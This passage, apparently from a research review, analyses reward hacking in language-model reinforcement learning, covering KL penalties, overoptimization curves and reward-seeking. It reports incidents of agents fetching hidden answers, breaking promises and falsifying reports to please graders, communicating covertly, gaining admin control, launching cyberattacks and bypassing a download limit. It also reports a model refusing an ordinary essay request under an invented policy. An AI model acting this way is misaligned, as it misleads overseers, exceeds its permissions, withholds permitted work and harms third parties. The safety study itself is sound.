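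Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities may depend on the training tasks and on the model's earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that it added abilities when the tasks were slightly harder than those the model had seen before, and only sharpened existing abilities when the tasks were familiar. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning started from a pretraining checkpoint, and suggests that the narrowing seen elsewhere comes from earlier fine-tuning on solutions. Researchers still disagree about what changes inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's distribution of outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

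By late 2026, the evidence suggested that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, mostly at the edge of what it can already do, though the model often loses other solutions in the process. This limit is weak protection against exploits because many of them combine familiar skills in new ways. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to exploit, combine and amplify skills the model already has.

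Sampling the base model wouldn't give a developer a reliable list of exploits either. As with calibrating best-of-n, a sample can miss rare exploits that a long training run could find because it makes far more attempts.

### Runs end, and episodes are short

Stopping a training run early protects against exploits that take a long time to find, but it also cuts off useful learning. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the model learns the task before it finds the exploits. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes through their data, and accuracy on new problems levelled off at about 72% after the fifth. Stopping there would have sacrificed little accuracy and removed three quarters of the opportunities to find an exploit. However, they weren't measuring reward hacking, and the models that Khalifa and colleagues had primed with cheating examples needed only 100 steps to start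 hacking.

Developers have often kept episodes short, ending them at a natural break such as the end of a reply, because credit is harder to assign in longer episodes. When reward comes only at the end, the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier choices deserve the credit. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, identify this sparse signal as the root of the credit-assignment problem.

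Training is short-sighted by accident when each recommendation is its own episode. Suppose an assistant that writes recommendations could flatter its overseer for a month until she stopped checking its work. Training would give the early flattery no credit for the easy approvals that followed. It would also give no credit for an unwelcome warning that saved her money later, and it would still reward any flattery that improved today's rating. OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, so a short horizon can encourage flattery that wins immediate approval while discouraging manipulation that takes longer to work.

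Training episodes are also getting longer. Lambert's account of 2026 training methods for agents that use tools describes episodes of more than 20 turns. In one project, training became less stable beyond 10 turns, and developers are working on fixes. They want longer episodes so that agents can do longer jobs, but lengthening episodes also removes the accidental short-sightedness that short episodes produce.

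Working for longer can help a model find exploits even without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Three models hacked, often only after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always did it again. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

### When weak search blocks good behaviour

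All these limits restrict the search for good behaviour as well as bad. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that correct solutions are fragile when a model reaches them only through repeated sampling. Training with a few rollouts can miss them, reinforce something else and make them even rarer.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue more broadly that poor exploration causes reward hacking. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games, for language models to play as text. In some games the model earns an observed reward, while a hidden score records whether it behaved as the designers intended. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

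In Boat Race, the model is supposed to run laps of a track but can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into this loop, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut reduces observed reward only when a supervisor is watching. The models took the shortcut, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25. Before training, the same models scored poorly on both measures, with no such gap between them. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and that training fixed that strategy in place before they encountered a safer one.

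The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and adding a bonus for varied output, but none of these fixed the problem. Larger groups might have done better, because every run compared only four rollouts at a time, and a route the model took once in a hundred attempts would appear in about 4% of groups that size.

Better exploration might not have helped in these two games, because the reward itself was flawed. Skipping the safe route earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away, so a perfect optimizer would skip it too. In Boat Race, a much larger model with no training on the game did run laps, and it earned an observed reward of about 24, barely more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. Even an agent that explored thoroughly would therefore have gained little by switching to laps.

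A third game, Island Navigation, is better evidence that weak search does harm, because its reward matches what the designers want. The model has to reach a goal without walking into water. It loses a point for each step, and drowning ends the episode, so a model that drowns quickly scores better than one that wanders. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, although reaching the goal would have earned far more. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, so in this game the stronger optimizer was also safer.

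### Which way each imperfection leans

Limited sampling tends to make training safer when honest successes are more common than the exploit, and does harm when they are rarer. Keeping the model close to its starting point has the same effect, but also preserves any bad habits it picked up earlier. Both limits favour honesty on tasks the model already does fairly well and the exploit on tasks at or beyond its limits, which are the tasks developers most want it to learn.

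Short episodes tend to help against manipulation that is rewarded later, but they don't stop manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Ending a training run is roughly neutral for safety, or slightly helpful if useful learning comes early. Rounding errors also look neutral, and noise in the training updates has no obvious tendency to help or harm safety. Locking in the first strategy that earns any reward is the most clearly harmful, because it can keep a model from learning to behave well even when the reward is right.

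## Does the protection last as training gets stronger?

A model that has missed an exploit for a thousand training steps may find it in the next ten thousand. Developers keep training for longer, on more kinds of tasks and with better algorithms, so accidental protection is useful only while it survives those changes. Experiments with reward models show a gradual decline that researchers can fit with a curve. In coding agents, new exploits have appeared late in training.

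### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

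With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast true reward improves at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

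The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If ten draws gave the best results, it would take about 740 draws to lose the whole gain. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. But reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, so developers can't use KL divergence to compare the pressure from the two methods.

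Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Weak optimization can help because a model that stays near its starting point keeps producing answers that the reward model can score accurately. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy equals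 the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, selecting for high proxy scores selects partly for luck. The true reward then rises only half as fast as the proxy, but it never falls.

The size of the trained language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that extra training, rather than extra capability alone, uses up the margin. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

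Later work has confirmed that performance follows a regular curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the amount of preference data used to train a proxy affects the results of optimizing against it. The study used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held across model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods.

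A gradual decline gives developers time to notice that training has gone too far, if they have a gold evaluator they trust. But these curves show averages, which can look fine while a rare and serious exploit becomes more common.

### Cheating that appears late in training

Coding agents usually learn from automated tests of their code rather than from reward models. Alibaba's Qwen team trained one such agent to fix bugs in real software projects. The projects' developers had already fixed these bugs, so an agent could earn its reward by looking up the fix in a later version. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team removed the links and labels that lead to later versions, which is a standard precaution.

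In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents found new ways to get the answers. Some reconnected their copy of the project to GitHub, the site that hosts it, and others downloaded the project again. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so rather than cut off access, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a keyword for network access, and told the agent why. Team members then read through the agents' work and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

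The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, for training with and without this block. Without the block, the agent learned to retrieve the real fixes as it became more capable, whereas with it the agent learned to work for longer, and its average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. A developer looking only at scores would have had trouble telling these two kinds of progress apart.

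The block is deliberate, but it limits only one family of exploits and doesn't reduce optimization pressure. It wouldn't stop an agent that found a copy of the fix on another site. The comparison also can't separate the effects of training pressure and capability, because both increased during the run.

A second developer, Xiaomi, saw a simpler version of the problem. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial run with the model Qwen3-32B in which the task files mistakenly still contained the later fixes. The researchers searched the model's work for commands such as "git log --all", which lists a project's whole history, and found that it tended to earn rewards by looking up those fixes. They used corrected files for their own model and found no cheating.

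Exploits can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned them. Khalifa and colleagues gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to models that had learned to cheat at arithmetic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after fine-tuning on examples that included some cheating, then reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

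### Learning to follow the grader

A model that cheats more after longer training may have learned a collection of tricks, or it may have learned to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores it) rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

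The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The more the two copies' behaviour differs, with each favouring the style it believes the grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the model is. Most tests used choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks.

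Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

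Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a task that was easiest to finish by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn reward, rather than simply making it less honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

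Counting suspicious behaviour would have missed most of this change, because the two checkpoints showed similar rates of it in the team's reward-seeking tests. They reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and chose an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Later checkpoints might also have learned the invented documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked these and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the results. Responses changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which supports their conclusion, since better recall should have strengthened those responses too. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from coding tasks.

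Another test used models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Each hacking model was compared with a model built from the same base, so this is better evidence that training can cause reward-seeking without a more capable base model. Ordinary training doesn't target hacking so directly, so its effect could be weaker.

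### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to study natural selection, to explain why a trait spreads during reinforcement learning. In the paper's simplified model, the average level of a trait, T, changes in one training step by

T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s).

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. A positive covariance means training favours answers with the trait.

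Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering. Flattering answers pass the grader 60% of the time, while other answers pass 40% of the time. If each step weights answers by their pass rate, flattery rises to 14.3% after one step and 86% after ten. This can happen even if flattery doesn't cause the higher pass rate, as long as it occurs alongside something that does. In the paper's simulations, a trait could change in different ways under the same reward curve, so a developer can't tell from rising reward how the trait is changing.

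Developers can sometimes predict which unwanted behaviours training will amplify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting whether reinforcement learning would amplify or suppress various unwanted behaviours, based on how common each was beforehand and how much reward it tended to earn. The developers then used filters and changes to the reward to reduce formulaic answers and unnecessary formatting. They also fitted the one constant in a related equation to a single training run, and the equation then predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. But like other methods based on sampling, measuring behaviours before training can miss rare exploits.

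Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures behind a trait. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

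A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can pass a task by using a trick that works only on that kind of task, or by reasoning about what the grader will reward, which works on every kind. At first it uses the trick 10,000 times as often. Each training update multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1 if the strategy works on the task being trained. After 200 updates on one kind of task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common.

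If the 200 updates are split evenly among 20 kinds of tasks, each with its own trick, then each trick gets ten updates and grows by a factor of 2.6. Reasoning about the grader benefits from all 200 updates and grows by a factor of 190 million, which makes it about 7,300 times as common as any one trick.

This assumes that what a model learns about graders on one task carries over fully to other tasks. If nothing carried over, reasoning about the grader would also get only ten updates for each kind of task, and the tricks would keep their advantage. The evidence is mixed. EleutherAI suspected that its Qwen 3 models failed to generalize hacking from one problem to another, while the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained transferred hacking from arithmetic to programming.

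Doing what the user wants also works across many tasks, so varied training should strengthen it too, as long as graders reward it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes. The effect of varied training therefore also depends on how many flawed graders it adds.

### Do more capable models hack more often?

The evidence on capability is less consistent, and Rogero (2026) calls it mixed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hacked more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, which measures how readily models exploit tests, more capable models also generally hacked more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, more capable models hacked less. METR detected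 more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

These results could all be accurate. Suppose a model hacks only when it can't solve a task honestly. If it solves a share s of tasks honestly and hacks a share h of the rest, its overall hacking rate is (1 − s) × h. Greater capability raises s, which leaves fewer tasks to hack, but it can also raise h, because the model gets better at finding exploits.

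Suppose a weaker model solves 30% of a benchmark and hacks 10% of the tasks it can't solve, while a stronger one solves 80% and hacks 25% of the tasks it can't solve. The weaker model then hacks 7% of all tasks and the stronger one 5%, so the stronger model looks safer. On a harder benchmark, where they solve 5% and 20%, the same models hack 9.5% and 20% of all tasks, so the weaker one looks safer.

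Results from Kunvar Thaman's benchmark fit this explanation. Rogero reports that models that don't hack standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. Thaman also found more hacking in models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that training pressure matters as well as capability, but models on the market usually differ in both, and in their safety training, so the causes are hard to separate.

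The trend in sophistication looks clearer. Rogero's early examples include a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. Another 16 attempts failed. In July, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

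OpenAI's models had already spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company then removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks on Hugging Face followed soon after.

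A list of incidents can exaggerate a trend, because newer models get harder tests, better tools and more scrutiny. But a hacking rate doesn't measure severity, since it counts an edited test file and a cyberattack as one hack each. So if a model has been safe only because it couldn't carry out complicated exploits, that protection can disappear even while its hacking rate falls.

### Protection lost when the reward changes

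A margin can also disappear without any increase in optimization pressure. This seems to have happened when OpenAI added the reward that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.1 points more than a flattering one under the existing rewards. Adding a reward that gives the flattering reply 0.2 points more than the candid one reverses the order, and the same amount of training then teaches the model to flatter.

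Rogero also describes a later, stranger case at OpenAI. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model trained with this reward learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its answers to fine-tune new models. By early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT were mentioning goblins far too often. The habit was mostly harmless, but it shows how the effects of a small error in one reward can pass from one model to the next.

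### The argument for training less hard

After the Hugging Face attacks, some commentators argued in August 2026 that developers were training models too hard on tasks at the edge of their ability. A typical example is a task that a model usually fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in 64 attempts. Developers like such tasks because models learn a lot from them. The critics thought these tasks also leave a model no slack, so it puts a high score ahead of any concern that doesn't help it finish the task, including honesty.

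The critics also pointed to Anthropic's research on internal states that work somewhat like emotions. When a model keeps failing at a task that seems impossible, a state resembling desperation activates and makes reward hacking more likely. If models spend most of their training on tasks they usually fail, they may often be in this state when they earn a reward. They suggested using tasks that a model can solve in about one of four attempts, and accepting slightly lower performance.

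Part of this argument follows from the fact that training reinforces whatever succeeds. If a model exploits a test in 0.1% of its attempts and solves the task honestly in 25%, exploits make up 0.4% of its successes. If it solves the task honestly in only 1.5% of attempts, that share rises to 6.3%. The training of Qwen3-Coder-Next also fits the argument, because its developers had removed the easiest tasks and saw new kinds of cheating late in training. However, they didn't train another version on easier tasks for comparison.

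Asking a model to behave doesn't reliably prevent hacking. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

One objection is that easier tasks may teach less, so a developer would need more of them to produce an equally capable model. Suppose each hard task teaches ten times as much as an easy one but does a hundred times as much damage to the model's behaviour. Replacing each hard task with ten easy ones would cut the damage by 90%. But if a hard task did only five times as much damage as an easy one, the same replacement would double the damage. Researchers haven't measured how much damage hard and easy tasks do relative to what they teach, so nobody knows whether the proposal would help.

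Another view is that reinforcement learning itself causes the trouble, however difficult the tasks are. Models first learn by imitating human writing, which gives them broadly human habits. On this view, each round of reinforcement learning then weakens those habits in favour of pursuing reward. If this is right, many easy tasks could do as much harm as a few hard ones.

There is also a commercial objection, because users often pay for the same persistence that leads to hacking. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Fable how a feature of a video game worked. When it found no explanation online, it got around a download limit, fetched 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled code and read through it to find the answer. A developer who trained that persistence away could lose customers to one who didn't.

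The critics also acknowledged that easier tasks would not fix flawed graders. If a mistake in a test prevents every legitimate solution from passing, any program that passes must exploit the test, however lightly the developer trains the model.

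## Is the KL penalty a safety limit or an accident?

The KL penalty keeps a model near where it started more directly than training less hard does. It subtracts from the model's reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty can be a designed limit, with a strength that the developer sets and that holds even for a perfect optimizer, if the reward is bounded, the penalty is strong enough and the reference model is fixed. Developers have often dropped one of these conditions, partly because they wanted the penalty for other reasons.

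### How much the penalty allows

Write r(y) for the proxy reward of an output y, π₀ for the reference model and π for the model in training. The developer maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over the model's outputs and β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. The best possible model is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that the results sum to one. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective peaks at π = π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting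 belief and the reward as the evidence.

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. The table applies this to an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million outputs, when the exploit earns a reward of 1 and every other output earns 0.

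| β | Largest possible multiplier | Exploit's share of outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | almost 100% |

When β is halved from 0.1 to 0.05, the exploit goes from occasional to nearly universal. That is the worst case, in which nothing else earns any reward. If ordinary answers earn 0.8, the exploit's odds relative to them rise by a factor of only exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.05 that factor is 55, so the exploit appears in about one output in 18,000. Like on-policy training, the penalty protects best on tasks the model already does well.

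An unbounded reward removes the cap on the multiplier. At β = 0.1, raising an exploit's score from 1 to 2 raises its multiplier from 22,000 to 485 million. Reward models often produce scores with no fixed maximum, so a developer who knows β still can't say how common an exploit could become.

### The price of a rare behaviour

Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to certainty requires a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Raising it to 50% requires 6.2 nats, and raising it to 1% requires only 0.08. KL divergence is an average over the new model's outputs, so a ten-thousandfold increase in a behaviour's probability adds little to the divergence while the behaviour remains uncommon.

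Best-of-n with a hundred draws moves a model at most 3.6 nats, well short of the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. Reinforcement learning can go further. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained language models with hard limits of 10 and 20 nats per conversation. The 20-nat limit would allow the one-in-a-million behaviour in every conversation, and the 10-nat limit would allow it in about three quarters of them.

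These totals can look tiny in a training log when they are averaged over tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 13.8 nats is about 0.014 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total instead.

### Why developers adopted it

Researchers used KL penalties to train dialogue systems before large language models existed. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert traces the idea to 2017 and describes how Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. Ziegler's team chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β, the weight of the penalty. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

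That version set its limit in nats and checked it continuously. Most developers later switched to a small fixed β, which penalizes divergence from the original model but doesn't cap it. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, a fixed penalty no longer restrained the model once it had discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a larger penalty kept it from learning anything, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit.

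Some commentators on AI alignment describe the KL penalty as accidental quantilization. Like the penalty, a quantilizer limits how much more likely any option can become than it was in a trusted starting distribution. They say developers arrived at much the same design because models produced gibberish without it, not because they were worried about safety.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) lists excessive optimization of the reward among the problems that the KL penalty is meant to reduce, along with language drift and the loss of earlier abilities. Commentators were still right to worry about this mix of motives, because a developer who values the penalty only for keeping text readable has no reason to keep it once something else does that.

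### Why developers dropped it

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, left out the KL penalty. It described the restriction as unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. This explains why the penalty would hinder training, but not why moving that far is safe. A better argument is that DAPO checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions, and such checks are much harder to fool than a reward model.

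A 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 on a mathematics competition when trained with DAPO, which removes the KL penalty, and 30 when trained with a standard version of GRPO. In the published breakdown, the gain comes from other changes, and there is no separate test of the penalty, so the result doesn't show that removing it helped.

Other developers removed the penalty for more practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, dropped it because a second copy of the model wouldn't fit in the memory of its two processors. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it so that the model would improve faster, while the published recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. A run of Olmo 2, an open model, also set β to zero. In Lambert's work on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses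 less severe but lowered the reward, so his team left it out of the final recipe.

Lambert defends the general trend by pointing out that checkable rewards are much less prone to this kind of failure than reward models. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem with a known answer, but less reassuring for coding agents, since the Qwen team's agent had a checkable reward and learned to download the answers.

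Some training runs need the KL penalty to stay stable. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training a model to answer questions about videos could easily collapse without the penalty, and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. But a penalty strong enough to stabilize training can still be too weak to prevent reward hacking. Their model was supposed to describe what it saw before answering, but it sometimes left the description out. When the researchers added a reward for length, it padded some answers with extra formatting tags.

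### What replaced it

Many newer controls limit how much a model changes in one update. DAPO, for example, kept a rule called clipping. Once a token has become 1.28 times as likely as it was when the model generated the sample, the algorithm stops pushing its probability up. An exploit might depend on a single token with a probability of one in a million. If each round of sampling raised that probability by the full 28%, the token would be nearly certain after about 56 rounds. Clipping would therefore delay the exploit only briefly once the model had found it by chance.

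Lambert describes similar controls in recipes from 2026. Agents now work through long episodes, and by the time an episode ends, the model in training may no longer match the version that produced it. The newer methods discard parts of the training signal where the two versions differ too much. They keep the training data relevant to the current model, but they don't measure how far that model has moved from the original.

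A KL penalty can have the same weakness if its reference model moves. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to navigate large codebases, penalizes distance from the previous version of the model. Developers can also train in several stages and reset the reference model at the start of each.

The formula for π\* shows how this drift accumulates. Each stage multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so k stages with the same reward have the same effect as one stage with β divided by k. With β = 1, the earlier one-in-a-million exploit makes up 2.7 outputs in a million after one stage, 2.2% of outputs after ten, 55% after fourteen, and 99.8% after twenty.

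No stage in this example moves the model more than about 0.12 nats from its current reference, yet the final model is 13.8 nats from the original. A developer who logs only the distance within each stage would see nothing alarming. Also measuring the distance from the original model would reveal the drift, but this requires keeping a copy of that model.

### Penalties that do less than their formula

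The cap of exp(1/β) also assumes that the training code optimizes the stated objective, but Shah and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Computing the exact KL divergence would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers the model has just written. The simplest estimate for an answer is the log of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model.

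Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct training signal on average, but adding it directly to the loss, which the training code minimizes, gives an average signal of exactly zero. A developer who adds it to the loss could set β, see a sensible divergence in the log and have no working penalty. GRPO usually puts a different estimate in the loss. That estimate does affect training, and training with it was stable in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, but it doesn't optimize the stated objective either.

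GRPO also complicates the meaning of β because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 acts like β = 0.01 on the original rewards. The same setting can therefore be a tighter limit on some prompts than on others, and it loosens as the scores within a group become more alike.

### Does it prevent reward hacking?

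In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a model that was already hacking its reward. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a gold evaluator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then used them as judges to provide the reward for training other models. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model trained with them eventually hacked them. The judges' scores rose, most of them to the maximum, while the gold evaluator's scores fell.

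The researchers repeated one of these experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Similar hacking appeared at every weight. Gao and colleagues had also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score.

Because of GRPO's rescaling, these weights don't correspond directly to the values of β in the table, and a stronger penalty might have worked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) had better results in *Correlated Proxies* when they tried a wide range of strengths. Their language model scored 16.37 on the gold evaluator before reinforcement learning and 9.16 after training with no penalty. With the best KL penalty it scored 16.81, so the penalty prevented the damage but improved the model only slightly.

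However, Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength that gave the highest gold score, and a developer without a trusted evaluator couldn't choose it that way. Experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues show that even a strong evaluator's scores can be misleading. When they trained models using judges that reasoned before scoring, the models also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But one had learned to refuse an ordinary request for an essay, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal.

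This trick emerged only after several hundred steps, and rewording the judge's instructions didn't stop it. The trick also won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The researchers trained these models without a KL penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented the trick. But a developer who tuned β to maximize the score from gpt-oss-120b could have accidentally selected for it.

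### When the proxy makes extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can work in principle. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if the reference model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some other model earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

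Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t², so that a reward above 1,000 turns up once in a million outputs. Raising that chance to 1% increases the average reward by about 20 and adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Rewards above a million turn up once in a trillion outputs. Raising their chance to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 20 but adds only 0.00015 nats, so exploiting more extreme errors in the proxy takes less KL divergence for the same gain.

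Such a model gets about the same true reward as the reference model, because almost all its outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but in their theorem the word means only that optimization achieves nothing. For a disaster to occur, the rare outputs would have to be extremely bad as well as highly rewarded.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward itself has no maximum. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only among mediocre outputs, so selecting for a very high proxy reward selects mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

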